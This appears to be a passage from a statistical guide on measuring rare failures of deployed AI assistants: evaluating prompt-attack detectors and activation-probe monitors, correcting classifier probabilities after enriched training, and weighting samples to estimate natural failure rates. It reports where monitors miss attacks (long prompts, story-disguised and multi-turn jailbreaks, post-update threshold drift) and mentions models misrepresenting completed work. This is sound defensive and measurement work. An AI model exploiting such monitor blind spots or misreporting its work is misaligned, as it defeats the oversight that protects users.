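Kramár and colleagues kept attacks and harmless prompts in separate test sets, so it is possible to see where each detector fails. Their training data contained 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary short prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. Attacks made up 62% of the total, although the researchers describe real attacks as very rare.

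The ordinary prompts included random user traffic, with personal information removed. The training traffic came from one Google product and the validation and test traffic from another. The researchers also used only non-coding prompts for validation and only coding prompts for testing. They split the data this way so that they wouldn't choose thresholds on the same kind of data they tested on.

The table compares three of their detectors. The attention probe, an existing design, learns which parts of a prompt to give most weight. The selected probe, a new design, averages over short stretches of text and uses the highest average, so a long prompt doesn't dilute a brief attack. The third detector is Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to look for attacks.

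| Test set | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts wrongly flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary requests in very long prompts | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short security questions | 10% | 6.7% | 14% |
| Security conversations over several turns | 3.3% | 11% | 20% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short attacks | 10% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
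| Attacks in very long prompts | 88% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns | 36% | 26% | 14% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks disguised as stories | 43% | 42% | 21% |

The attention probe, which was trained only on short prompts, missed 88% of the attacks in very long ones. The researchers also combine the nine rates into a single score, in which false alarms on ordinary prompts count ten times as much as missed attacks. The attention probe's combined error is 3.5%, compared with 2.6% for the selected probe. Someone who saw only these two numbers would have little reason to suspect that the attention probe missed so many attacks in very long prompts.

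None of the rates is an estimate for Gemini's traffic as a whole. For example, the selected probe's false-positive rate of 0.7% on ordinary short prompts comes from coding prompts only. The researchers also treated the sampled traffic as harmless. This is reasonable when attacks are rare, but any real attack the probe caught would be counted as a false alarm.

Records easily become incomplete, even in a careful paper like this one. It lists harmless security questions among the training data, but its breakdown of the 3,175 examples has no separate entry for them. Its table of dataset sizes also still counts all 2,147 long attack prompts, including the 1,711 that the researchers removed.

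### When a uniform sample is impossible

Privacy rules often put part of the traffic out of reach. The simplest response is to sample uniformly from the rest and narrow the population definition to match, as OpenAI did. The developer can then work out how much the missing part could matter. Suppose 30% of customers' conversations are off limits and the other 70% have a failure rate of 0.02%. Then

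overall rate = 70% × 0.02% + 30% × rate in the missing part

The overall rate is 0.014% if the missing conversations never fail, and 0.044% if they fail five times as often as the others. This calculation needs only a count of the missing conversations, which the developer may be able to keep without storing what anyone wrote.

The developer can also run the grader inside the protected system and keep only the grader's label and the item's record. The developer can then estimate a base rate without retaining the text, but can't regrade the conversations if it later finds a flaw in the grader.

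Missing logs are harder to work around. If the system stored only conversations that triggered an alarm, no later weighting can account for failures in the other conversations, because they had no chance of being selected. The developer has to start storing a random sample of all conversations and wait for the data to collect.

Researchers outside the company usually have no access to its traffic, but they can use conversations that people have agreed to publish. The best-tested source is WildChat, a set of 1 million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users agreed to publication in exchange for free access to ChatGPT models. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, took a random 100,000 of these conversations and had five newer OpenAI models each write a new final reply. They compared the failure rates in these replies with those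 in OpenAI's own traffic, across 19 types of failure.

For the three most recent models, the WildChat rates were wrong by a factor of about three on average. Across all five models, 95% of the rates were wrong by a factor of 11 or less. If a developer had 200 failures a month, an error of a factor of 11 would put the estimate at about 18 or 2,200. Estimates this accurate are good enough to separate common failures from very rare ones, but not to plan how many reviewers to hire.

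The errors were much larger for six types of failure connected with tools and longer tasks, such as misrepresenting what work the model had completed. WildChat contains few conversations of that kind. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user turns, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll work at OpenAI and could check their estimates against private data only for OpenAI's models. Since WildChat's conversations were with ChatGPT models, they may be a poorer guide to how often other companies' systems fail.

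## Training a failure detector on enriched data and restoring its probabilities

A detector trained on the balanced set of 2,000 failures and 2,000 successes gives scores that are far too high for natural traffic. Several methods can convert these scores into usable probabilities, and they differ mainly in what they assume about the training data and how many natural failures they need.

### Prior correction

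Since a detector's odds are the training odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence, dividing by the training odds leaves only the evidence. Multiplying by the natural odds then gives the risk in natural traffic:

corrected odds = detector's odds × natural odds / training odds

For the balanced set, the formula divides the detector's odds by 4,999. A score of 90% becomes a risk of 0.18%, the same figure as in the second section, and a score of 99% becomes a risk of 1.9%.

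If this detector gives a case a score of 90%, one trained on the pooled table would give the same evidence only 14%. The formula divides the second detector's odds by about 94, which again gives a probability of 0.18%.

For probabilities instead of odds, write p for the detector's score, π for the natural base rate and t for the share of failures in the training set. Then

corrected probability = p · (π/t) / [p · (π/t) + (1 − p) · (1 − π)/(1 − t)]

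On the log-odds scale, the correction subtracts the same number from every score (8.5 for the balanced set). In a logistic regression, the developer can instead subtract that number from the intercept and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) note in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* that the two procedures are equivalent for such models.

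The idea comes from case-control studies, in which epidemiologists recruit people who have a disease and a similar number who don't. The share of sick people in the study depends on how people were recruited, so the researchers need outside information to work out anyone's actual risk. King and Zeng described the correction for political scientists in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (2001), using wars as one example. For classifiers in general, Liu credits the formula to Elkan (2001) and to Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002).

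Prior correction keeps the order of the scores, so it doesn't affect AUC, but it does change the appropriate threshold. If reviewers want to read every conversation with at least a 1% risk of failure, the threshold on the uncorrected score is 98.1%.

The corrected probabilities are only as accurate as the base rate used to compute them. A natural sample of 100,000 would usually contain between 12 and 28 failures, so the corrected risk for a score of 90% could range from 0.11% to 0.25%.

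### The formula assumes that only the proportions changed

Prior correction is exact if the training set has a different proportion of failures from natural data but the same distribution of examples within each class. Random undersampling of successes meets this condition because the successes that remain are still representative.

Stress-test data usually violate the condition for both failures and successes. The failures come from tricks the red team thought of. The successes are mostly attacks the assistant resisted, which look nothing like an ordinary conversation about bread.

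Suppose that in a month of traffic, 20% of the 200 failures involve role-play, compared with 1% of the successes. Role-play is then 20 times as common among failures, and a role-play conversation has a 0.40% risk of failure. Suppose also that the red team relies heavily on role-play, so that it appears in 60% of the stress-test failures and 30% of the stress-test successes. The table shows what a detector that knew only whether a conversation involved role-play would predict after prior correction:

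| | Risk with role-play | Risk without | Forecast failures in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural traffic (true values) | 0.40% | 0.016% | 200 |
| Trained on stress-test failures and successes | 0.04% | 0.011% | 117 |
| Trained on stress-test failures and natural successes | 1.2% | 0.008% | 199 |

If both the failures and the successes come from the stress test, the corrected risk for role-play is ten times too low, because the detector was also trained on role-play attacks that didn't break the assistant. If the developer combines stress-test failures with natural successes, the risk for role-play is three times too high and the risk for everything else is half what it should be, so no single adjustment to the odds could fix both errors.

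The last row also shows that the total can be correct even when the predictions for particular types of conversation are wrong. The forecast of 199 failures is almost exactly right, but it puts about 119 of them in role-play conversations, where only 40 occur. A developer who checked only the total would conclude that the correction had worked.

Natural successes are still a better choice than stress-test successes. An ungraded random sample can supply plenty of them, and the developer then has to worry only about whether the red team's failures resemble natural ones. But the detector can then learn to tell the red team's writing from everyone else's.

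### A failed correction after synthetic oversampling

Liu also tested prior correction on models trained with SMOTE's synthetic cases. These models used gradient boosting, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence. The correction made no statistically significant difference to the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies, which was 9.0 percentage points before and 9.6 after. On *adult*, a dataset of census records, the gap grew from 3.5 to 8.2 points.

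Liu's explanation is that SMOTE changes what positive cases look like as well as how many there are, which violates the formula's condition. This is plausible, but Liu describes it as a hypothesis, and the results are also consistent with another explanation. The same boosting models had a gap of 8.2 points without oversampling, so even a formula that perfectly reversed the effect of SMOTE would have left most of the error.

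The formula may also have corrected for a much larger shift than SMOTE caused. In *adult*, SMOTE raised the share of positive cases in training from 24% to 50%, but the predictions were off by only 3.5 points. In the clinical simulations described earlier, by contrast, balancing shifted the predictions of logistic regression by almost exactly the theoretical amount. Flexible models can fit the synthetic cases without raising their scores much elsewhere, in which case dividing their odds by the full factor makes the scores too low.

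A developer can check for this before applying the formula by running the detector on a random sample of traffic and averaging the corrected scores. An average far below the estimated base rate suggests that the formula has overcorrected. An average close to the base rate doesn't prove that the individual scores are right, as the role-play example shows.

Liu concludes that prior correction works after random undersampling, but tested the formula only on the SMOTE models. The conclusion relies on earlier research by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues (2015).

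### Recalibrating on natural data

Recalibration estimates the relationship between scores and failures from data, so it can correct errors unrelated to the share of failures in the training data. The developer runs the trained detector on held-out labelled items, then fits a simple second model that turns each score into a probability. The two most common methods are Platt scaling, which fits a logistic regression with the score as its only input, and isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases.

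In Liu's experiments, both methods worked much better than prior correction. Averaged over the five datasets and both types of model (random forests and gradient boosting), the gap after SMOTE fell from 6.1 points to 2.1 with Platt scaling and 2.5 with isotonic regression. The gap without resampling or recalibration was 5.2 points. On every dataset, a recalibrated model had the smallest gap.

Recalibrating the SMOTE models lowered their AUC by 0.019, from 0.867 to 0.848, partly because Liu had to set aside 30% of the training data for it. Liu reports a loss of 0.002, which is the difference between the recalibrated models and models trained without SMOTE. Liu recalibrated only SMOTE models, so the experiments don't show whether the method would work on the badly distorted undersampled models. The worst of those had only about 50 training examples, and recalibration can't add information that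 a detector never learned.

The results on Liu's rarest outcome are also weaker evidence than they appear. That dataset has only 34 positive cases (1.4% of the total), and about eight of them were available for recalibration after the splits. Platt scaling still reduced the gap to 0.4 points, but a model that gave every case a probability of 1.4% would also have had a gap close to zero, even though its output would not separate positive cases from negative ones.

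This problem is worse in the running example. A detector that gave every conversation a score of 0% would have an average gap of 0.02 percentage points. The developer would learn more by grouping conversations into score bands and comparing the predicted and actual number of failures in each band.

### Why 20 natural failures are few

The natural holdout contains 20 failures. If the developer sorted them into five bands by score, each band might contain four. An observed count of four is consistent with a true average anywhere from about one to ten, so the estimated risk in each band could be wrong by a factor of two or more in either direction. An isotonic regression fitted to so few failures would mostly reflect chance.

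Twenty failures are enough to estimate the overall level of risk to within about 40%. Prior correction already uses them for this, because its base rate comes from the same sample. The developer needs more failures to learn whether high scores are too high and low scores too low.

Studies of recalibration typically have many positive cases. In their simulations, Phelps and colleagues used calibration sets of 100,000 and 1,000,000 cases, with outcome rates of about 0.2%, 2% and 11%. Even the smaller set with the rarest outcome would contain about 220 positive cases. At a base rate of 0.02%, the developer would have to grade 1.1 million random conversations, more than a month of traffic, to find that many.

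Recalibrating on the frozen holdout would also make it unusable as a test set. The developer would have to grade a second random sample of 100,000, which would add only about 20 failures. With less grading, the developer could instead grade a larger share of high-scoring conversations than of others and use sampling weights to restore the natural proportions.

Recalibrating on stress-test data would avoid the shortage, but the curve would then describe the wrong population. A score of 90% would again mean that 90% of similar *stress-test* prompts lead to failures.

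### Platt scaling after undersampling

Platt scaling needs fewer failures than isotonic regression because it estimates only two numbers. But it assumes that the relationship between score and risk has a particular shape, and Phelps and colleagues show that undersampling can make this assumption wrong.

Suppose a detector is perfect for its undersampled training data, and the developer kept all the failures but only a share k of the successes. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of failure in the full data are

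log-odds of failure = log(k) + log-odds of the detector's score

Platt scaling instead fits

log-odds of failure = a + b × the detector's score

A straight line in the score can't match a straight line in the log-odds of the score, whatever values a and b take. The two differ most near 0% and 100%, where a small change in the score is a large change in the odds. In the running example, k is 1/4,999. If the Platt curve is right at scores of 50% and 90%, it gives the following results higher up:

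| Detector's score | True risk | Risk according to Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| 99% | 1.9% | 0.29% |
| 99.9% | 17% | 0.31% |

A curve fitted to real data would spread the error differently but could not remove it. Here Platt scaling gives conversations with a 17% risk almost the same probability as those with a 2% risk, and these are the conversations a reviewer most needs to tell apart. Phelps and colleagues point out that the error is easy to overlook because Platt scaling still greatly improves on the uncorrected scores.

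The simplest remedy is to convert the score to log-odds before fitting the logistic regression. The regression can then reproduce prior correction exactly for a perfect detector, and it can also correct some detectors whose scores are consistently too extreme or too cautious.

Ordinary Platt scaling is still correct for a detector that pushes its scores towards 50% along the S-shaped curve that Platt scaling assumes. Phelps and colleagues prove that it then gives the right probabilities both with and without undersampling. They advise that Platt scaling might suit an undersampled detector if it would have suited the same detector trained on all the data. Otherwise, they recommend starting from the log-odds and fitting a smooth curve instead of a straight line. This worked well across their simulations and on a forestry dataset, but fitting a curve needs more failures than fitting a line.

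### Weighting the training data

The developer can also correct the proportions during training by weighting the examples. In the balanced set, each success would have to count 4,999 times as much as each failure. If the model fits the data well, weighting should give roughly the same probabilities as prior correction, but with more random error. A single failure mislabelled as a success would outweigh all 2,000 correctly labelled failures combined.

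Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth studied weights for individual examples in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (2021). In active learning, a model repeatedly picks the unlabelled items it would learn most from, and people label them. The labelled set contains too many unusual items, much as a stress test does, so the average error on it overstates the average error in the population.

Their weighted estimator is called LURE, for "levelled unbiased risk estimator". Suppose the model chooses M items, one at a time, from a pool of N. The m-th item had a probability q of being the next choice, and its weight is

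weight = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1 / ((N − m + 1) · q) − 1]

There are N − m + 1 items left at that point, so a uniform choice would give each a probability of 1/(N − m + 1). With that probability, the term in square brackets is zero and the weight is 1. If the model picks 1,000 items for labelling from a pool of a million, an item that was ten times as likely to be picked as under uniform choice gets a weight of about 0.1, and one that was a tenth as likely gets about 10. The rest of the formula corrects for the model never picking the same item twice. Dividing by q alone would omit this correction and could leave the estimate wrong however many items people labelled.

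The estimate is unbiased only if every item in the pool has some chance of selection. If a method always picks the top-ranked item, Farquhar and colleagues suggest having it pick at random with a small probability. Their weights would work for production conversations that the developer selected with known probabilities. The formula can't be applied to prompts that red-teamers made up, because those prompts have no selection probability.

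In the experiments, weighting helped simple models and slightly hurt neural networks. With linear regression, the weighted model came close to the one that labelling the entire pool would have produced. A neural network with about 80,000 parameters was trained to recognise handwritten digits, using data with noisy labels and unequal numbers of each digit. Weighting slightly raised its error on new images and slightly lowered its accuracy. Several variations of the experiment gave similar or neutral results.

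Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to two biases that partly cancel. A flexible network memorises some of its training data, which makes its training error too low, while choosing difficult examples makes the error too high. Correcting only the second bias therefore leaves the training error too low.

Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, tested this explanation with a type of neural network that overfits less. If the explanation were right, weighting should have helped these networks, but it made almost no difference. They propose that weighting removes bias but adds random error, and that these effects roughly cancel out. However, they give contradictory accounts of whether overfitting or selection caused the larger bias in their networks, so it is unclear whether the experiment was a fair test.

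Both explanations suggest that weighting will help little in training a large neural detector. Farquhar and colleagues recommend weighting more strongly for evaluating a finished model, where overfitting to the selected examples is no longer a concern.

Many software packages offer "class weights", which do the opposite and make rare cases count *more*. Liu recommends them over resampling for people who need accurate probabilities, because they raised the average gap only from 5.2 to 5.8 points. But on the *adult* dataset, class weights raised the gap from 2.2 to 3.9 points, while SMOTE, a resampling method, raised it only to 2.4. Class weights also change the odds that the model learns from, so there is no general reason to expect its probabilities to stay accurate.

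### Telling the detector where each item came from

If the training data contain both natural and stress-test items, the developer can give the detector the source of each item as an extra input. A logistic regression would learn a separate intercept for each source but use the same weights for threats, role-play and other evidence. In deployment, the developer sets the source input to "natural" for every conversation.

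This lets the source label account for the stress test's high failure rate, so the detector is less likely to treat the red team's writing style as a sign of failure. But the starting level for natural traffic depends on the natural failures in the training set, and with only a handful of them, it would be no more certain than the base rate used in prior correction. The method also assumes that the same evidence indicates failure equally strongly in both sources. The developer can let the detector learn a different strength for each source, but that also takes more natural failures.

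AdvProp, a related method for image classifiers, uses separate normalisation layers for ordinary images and for images that an attacker has altered. Normalisation layers rescale the numbers inside a neural network according to their average and spread. Altered images produce different averages from ordinary ones, and mixing the two gives values that suit neither. Xie, Tan and colleagues introduced AdvProp in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2020). They trained one network on both kinds of image, then used only the normalisation layers for ordinary images. With this method, training on altered images improved accuracy on ordinary ones. Both kinds of image still share most of what the network learns. AdvProp is designed to improve accuracy, so a detector trained this way would still need its probabilities checked.

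### What enrichment does to ordinary performance

Adding stress-test data to the training set could also make a detector worse at ordinary cases. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied this in an early paper on detectors for language models, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained a classifier to spot sentences that introduced an injury to a character, and used it to filter the output of a model that wrote story continuations.

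The original training set had 166,210 examples, of which about 10% involved an injury. The researchers replaced 18,910 of these, or about 11%, with examples designed to fool the classifier. Some came from contractors working by hand, some from contractors using a tool that suggested which words to change, and some from a language model that paraphrased successful attacks. The share of these new examples that involved injuries ranged from 21% to 62%, depending on the source.

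Contractors took longer to find examples that the new classifier missed. With the tool, the time rose from 13 minutes for the original classifier to 26 minutes for the new one. Without the tool, it rose from 20 to 44 minutes.

To measure ordinary performance, the researchers collected 100,033 new examples without searching for injuries, and 2,447 of them contained one. The original and final classifiers each missed two of these, and both wrongly rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences.

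Adversarial training therefore did no visible harm, but the test could have failed to detect a fairly large change. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere between 0.01% and 0.3%. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling is an inefficient way to compare such reliable classifiers. The original training set was also enriched, with about four times the natural share of injuries, so the experiment did not compare enriched training data with natural data.

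The researchers also did not need accurate probabilities. They set each threshold as low as they could without noticeably reducing the quality of the stories, and so rejected any sentence with a score above about 0.2%. A developer who only needs a filter can choose a threshold this way without correcting the scores.

Recent work tries to choose which failures to add. In *Learning What to Fail On*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026) improved models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. A language model generates difficult examples, and the method keeps those that the target model gets wrong but three other models all give the intended label. It groups these failures by type and learns which types are most useful for retraining. Its reward rises when the target model improves on difficult examples and falls when the model gets worse on the original kind of data, which the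 researchers call forgetting.

Accuracy rose from 75.0% to 81.0% on ANLI, a set of deliberately difficult examples, and from 88.5% to 92.6% on SNLI, the model's original training dataset. Mixing the original data back in helped, since training on the selected failures alone gave 90.5% on SNLI. That was still better than the original model, so forgetting doesn't seem to have been a serious problem here.

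These results suggest that training on well-chosen failures can improve a detector without making it worse at ordinary cases. Kazoom and colleagues measured accuracy on benchmarks, so the results do not show that the detector's scores would be accurate probabilities.

### Thresholds that fail after a model update

An activation probe's scores can change when the developer updates the model it monitors. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the effect of such updates. They trained activation probes to detect harmful prompts, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones, and set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the language model with a later version and left the probes and thresholds unchanged.

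The test covered 18 cases in two groups of nine. In the first group, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in eight cases. In the second, it at least doubled in two cases and fell by more than half in one. Most updates in the first group turned a raw language model into one that follows instructions, while most in the second replaced one instruction-following model with another. The two groups also used different prompt formats, so the comparison can't show which kind of update is riskier.

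The largest increase in the false alarm rate was from 1.01% to 15.12%, after an update to Mistral-7B. For a developer with a million conversations a month, that would mean about 150,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. AUC barely changed, from 0.917 to 0.911. In the case where the false alarm rate fell, the activation probe caught 73.8% of harmful prompts before the update and 36.5% afterwards, while AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

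AUC stayed almost the same because the updates mostly shifted and stretched all the scores together. In the second group, the change in the average and spread of the harmless scores alone predicted the new false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 measurements across several layers of each model. The prediction was that close in 77.3% of the 22 measurements where the rate had changed substantially.

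Shire and Kim compared several repairs that need no new labels. The table shows the false-positive rate after each repair as a multiple of the 1% target, across the nine cases in the first group:

| Repair | False-positive rate relative to target |
|---|---|
| Reset the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts | 0.98 to 1.02 |
| Flag the same share of live traffic as before, with 1% of it harmful before and after | 0.98 to 1.09 |
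| Flag the same share of live traffic as before, with the harmful share rising from 1% to 5% | 0.12 to 0.31 |
| Rescale the activations using the balanced training prompts | 1.01 to 1.71 |
| Rescale the activations using live traffic, 1% of it harmful | 4.7 to 24 |

Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts worked best. The developer in the running example could do this with the ungraded random sample it used to set the original threshold. Fresh prompts worked about as well in the study, but they have to come from the same population.

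A detector limited to flagging a fixed share of live traffic can miss most harmful prompts when attacks become more common, because the extra harmful prompts use up that share and raise the threshold. In the test where harmful prompts rose to 5% of all prompts, the activation probes caught only 21% to 32% of them.

Rescaling on live traffic works poorly because the training data is enriched. The activation probes measure each activation relative to its average. That average lies midway between harmful and harmless prompts in the balanced training set, but close to the harmless ones in live traffic. Using the live-traffic average therefore moves ordinary prompts to where borderline prompts used to be, which raises their scores.

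Converting the new model's activations back into the old model's format preserved AUC but did not reliably restore the false-positive rate. The rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine first-group cases with one conversion method and in six of the nine with the other.

Resetting the threshold restores the false-positive rate but not necessarily the share of harmful prompts caught. In the Mistral-7B case, the activation probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the reset. The study covered models with up to 9 billion parameters and did not test whether scores were accurate as probabilities. The developer would also need graded outputs from the new model to restore accurate probabilities, because an update can change the base rate as well as the scores.

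## Estimating the natural rate from a sample that over-represents failures

In the running example, the developer graded 100,000 random conversations and found about 20 failures. Suppose people now do the grading, and the developer can afford only 10,000 labels for the month. A uniform sample of that size would contain 2 failures on average, and about one sample in seven would contain none. The developer can estimate the failure rate more precisely by sampling risky-looking conversations more heavily, as long as it knows how much more heavily it sampled them.

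### Weighting by the chance of selection

Let c be a conversation's chance of selection, and let y be 1 if the conversation is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which two survey statisticians published in 1952, counts each failure in the sample 1/c times:

estimated number of failures = Σ y / c, summed over the sampled conversations

The factor 1/c is the sampling weight. A failure that had a 10% chance of selection counts as ten, because on average the sample includes only one in ten such failures.

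The estimate is right on average because each conversation enters the sum with probability c and adds y/c when it does, so its average contribution is c × y/c = y. Adding these average contributions over the month gives the true number of failures, and dividing by the number of conversations gives the failure rate. The selection probabilities can be very unequal, but the developer must know them, and none can be zero, since a conversation that can't be selected never enters the sum.

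The simplest design divides the traffic into groups, or strata, and samples uniformly within each. If group h contains N_h of the N conversations and the developer labels n_h of them, each has a chance of n_h / N_h, and the estimator becomes

estimated rate = Σ (N_h / N) × share of failures among the group's labels

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased for any division into groups and any split of the labels among them, as long as every group gets at least one label. A poor division only makes the estimate less precise.

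Social media companies already measure rule-breaking content this way. For example, if violations were more common among views in Groups than in Feed, Meta would sample views in Groups at a higher rate.

### Splitting 10,000 labels

Suppose a detector flags 1% of the month's traffic, or 10,000 conversations, and these contain 150 of the 200 failures. The failure rate is then 1.5% among flagged conversations and 0.005% among the other 990,000. If p_h is the failure rate in group h, the variance of the estimated number of failures is

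variance = Σ N_h² · p_h · (1 − p_h) / n_h

The variance is smallest when the number of labels in each group is proportional to N_h · √(p_h · (1 − p_h)), a rule known as Neyman allocation. Here it assigns 1,473 labels to the flagged conversations and 8,527 to the rest. The table shows the best split for detectors of different quality. The relative standard error is the typical size of the chance error, as a percentage of the true rate.

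| Share of failures flagged | Labels for flagged conversations | Relative standard error | Unweighted rate ÷ true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector (uniform sample) | about 100 | 71% | 1 |
| 50% | 909 | 55% | 5 |
| 75% | 1,473 | 41% | 11 |
| 90% | 2,300 | 29% | 21 |
| 99% | 4,975 | 14% | 49 |

A uniform sample would need about 29,000 labels to bring the error down to 41%, and about 255,000 to reach 14%. (The formula ignores the benefit of never drawing the same conversation twice. In the last row, where the developer labels half of the flagged conversations, this would lower the error from 14% to 12%.)

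The last column shows the result of forgetting the weights. With the best detector, the 10,000 labels would include about 98 failures, an apparent rate of 0.98%.

Dividing the labels in proportion to each group's share of the failures can make the estimate no more accurate than uniform sampling would. If the flagged conversations contain 75% of the failures and so get 7,500 of the labels, the relative error is 71%. The error is this large because only 2,500 labels are left for the 990,000 unflagged conversations, so each failure found there counts as 396 failures in the estimate.

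### Failures the detector misses

With the detector that flags 75% of failures, the unflagged conversations contain a quarter of the failures but account for 85% of the variance. The sample contains about 22 flagged failures, and each counts as 6.8 failures in the estimate. It contains only 0.43 unflagged failures on average, and each counts as 116. About 65% of samples contain no unflagged failures, and their estimates average 150 failures. Another 28% contain exactly one, and their estimates average 266. The estimator is unbiased, but few estimates are close to the true total of 200.

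The developer may also underestimate the error. A group with no observed failures appears to have no variance, so in those 65% of samples the calculated standard error would be only about 21% of the estimate. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes this problem at YouTube, which samples videos to measure how many break its rules. Labeling fewer low-risk videos makes violations among them even scarcer in the sample. YouTube uses the stratified Wilson interval, a confidence interval that allows for small counts in each group.

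Even with a detector that flags 99% of failures, the 2 failures it misses account for half of the variance. The 14% error also depends on the detector actually flagging 99%. Suppose the developer splits the labels for a 99% detector, but the detector flags only 75% of failures. The relative error is then 50%, and there is a 78% chance that the sample includes none of the 50 missed failures, so the developer probably wouldn't notice.

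*Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) shows that the number of labels needed to measure a detector's sensitivity with a uniform sample is inversely proportional to the base rate. To measure a sensitivity of 75% with a standard error of 5 percentage points, the developer would need about 75 failures, which would take about 375,000 labels at a base rate of 1 in 5,000. The paper proposes labelling in batches and using the results of each batch to update each item's probability of selection for the next. This method matched or beat four others in six of seven test cases. It can correct a detector's blind spot, but only after the sample includes a failure that the detector missed there.

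### Importance weights

The developer can also give every conversation its own chance of selection, based on its risk score. In the notation of the first section, P is the distribution of natural inputs, Q is the distribution the developer samples from, and f(x) is the probability of failure on input x. Then

Σ P(x) · f(x) = Σ Q(x) · [P(x) / Q(x)] · f(x)

The left side is the natural failure rate. The right side is an average under Q, with each result weighted by the ratio P(x)/Q(x), called the importance weight. Uesato and colleagues note that the estimate is unbiased if Q gives a positive probability to every natural input on which the system can fail.

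They and Liu at YouTube both show that the estimate is most precise when Q is proportional to P(x) · √f(x), so a conversation with 100 times the risk should be ten times as likely to enter the sample. This is Neyman allocation again, because the standard deviation of a rare yes-or-no outcome is roughly the square root of its probability.

Pinterest has used importance weights in daily production for over a year to estimate what share of views go to content that violates a policy, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). Each item gets a value w, equal to its views multiplied by the sum of its risk score and a small constant. The system picks a random number U between 0 and 1 for each item, computes −log(U)/w, and samples the items with the smallest results. If τ is the cutoff,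 an item's chance of selection is about 1 − exp(−w · τ).

The small constant lets even items with scores near zero enter the sample. A language model then labels the selected items without using the risk scores. If the scores get worse over time, the estimate becomes less precise but stays unbiased. Pinterest can also raise the scores to a power to make the sampling more or less selective. Dobi and colleagues advise using the smallest power that finds enough violations, while monitoring the effective sample size.

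### Effective sample size and very large weights

Effective sample size measures how much precision a sample loses because its weights are uneven. Pinterest uses a standard formula by the statistician Leslie Kish:

effective sample size = (Σ weights)² / Σ weights²

For 10,000 equal weights, the formula gives 10,000. For the design with 1,473 flagged and 8,527 unflagged conversations, it gives about 8,700, even though that design estimates the failure rate as precisely as 29,000 labels from a uniform sample would. The formula uses only the weights, so its result doesn't include the precision gained by putting extra labels in the group with most of the failures. It is a better guide for quantities unrelated to risk, such as the share of conversations in Spanish.

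The formula is more informative when applied to the failures alone. If the sample contains 22 flagged failures and one unflagged failure, the 23 failures have an effective sample size of about 5, because the unflagged failure makes up 44% of the estimate.

When each conversation has its own chance of selection, some weights can be much larger. If a conversation had one chance in 100,000 of entering the sample and turns out to be a failure, it counts as 100,000 failures, and the estimated rate jumps from 0.02% to about 10%. Such jumps are rare enough that the estimator is right on average, but this hardly helps a developer who draws only one sample. Capping the largest weights afterwards would prevent the jumps but bias the estimate downwards.

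YouTube solves this by drawing part of the sample from ordinary traffic. If a share λ of the draws comes from P and the rest from the risk-based distribution, P/Q cannot exceed 1/λ. Liu suggests a λ between 0.1 and 0.5. With λ at 0.2, the developer would draw about 2,000 of its 10,000 conversations uniformly, and no sampled failure could count as more than 500 failures.

Missing labels can also make the weights wrong. If reviewers start with the highest-scoring videos, the unlabeled ones will mostly have low scores. YouTube can correct for this by dividing by the number of labels each group actually received, if the unlabeled videos resemble the labeled ones in their group.

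Developers can apply importance weights to a model's outputs as well as its inputs, which helps them estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in a sample of this kind.

### Why hand-written stress tests cannot be weighted back

This correction doesn't work for the red team's 10,000 prompts because they have no known selection probability. Searching the logs for their exact text doesn't help either, since most long prompts occur at most once in natural traffic.

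The developer could try to weight *kinds* of prompt instead. In the earlier example, about 1% of natural conversations involved role-play, compared with 36% of the stress-test prompts. The assistant failed on 33% of the stress-test prompts with role-play and 12.5% of those without. If the developer reweights the prompts so that role-play counts for 1%, the estimated rate falls from 20% to 12.7%. This is still over 600 times the true rate, because the prompts without role-play are also attacks, and the reweighting uses them to represent ordinary conversations.

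Finer categories would make the stress-test prompts in each category more like natural ones, but many categories would then contain no stress tests. Farquhar and colleagues show that when some items have no chance of being selected, the estimate omits exactly those items' contribution to the total. If the red team never tries the kinds of input that cause 80 of the month's 200 failures, even perfect weights for all other inputs would give a rate of 0.012% instead of 0.02%.

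Other stress tests use inputs that almost never occur in deployment. A jailbreak in a cipher that the tester invented may reveal a serious weakness, but if no customer would ever send it, it should get almost no weight in the estimate of the natural rate.

### Estimating the weights with a classifier

When the probabilities are unknown, the developer can estimate P/Q from the data by training a classifier to tell natural inputs from stress tests, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives an input a probability d of being natural, the estimated weight is d / (1 − d). The natural inputs don't need grading, so the developer can use as many as it likes.

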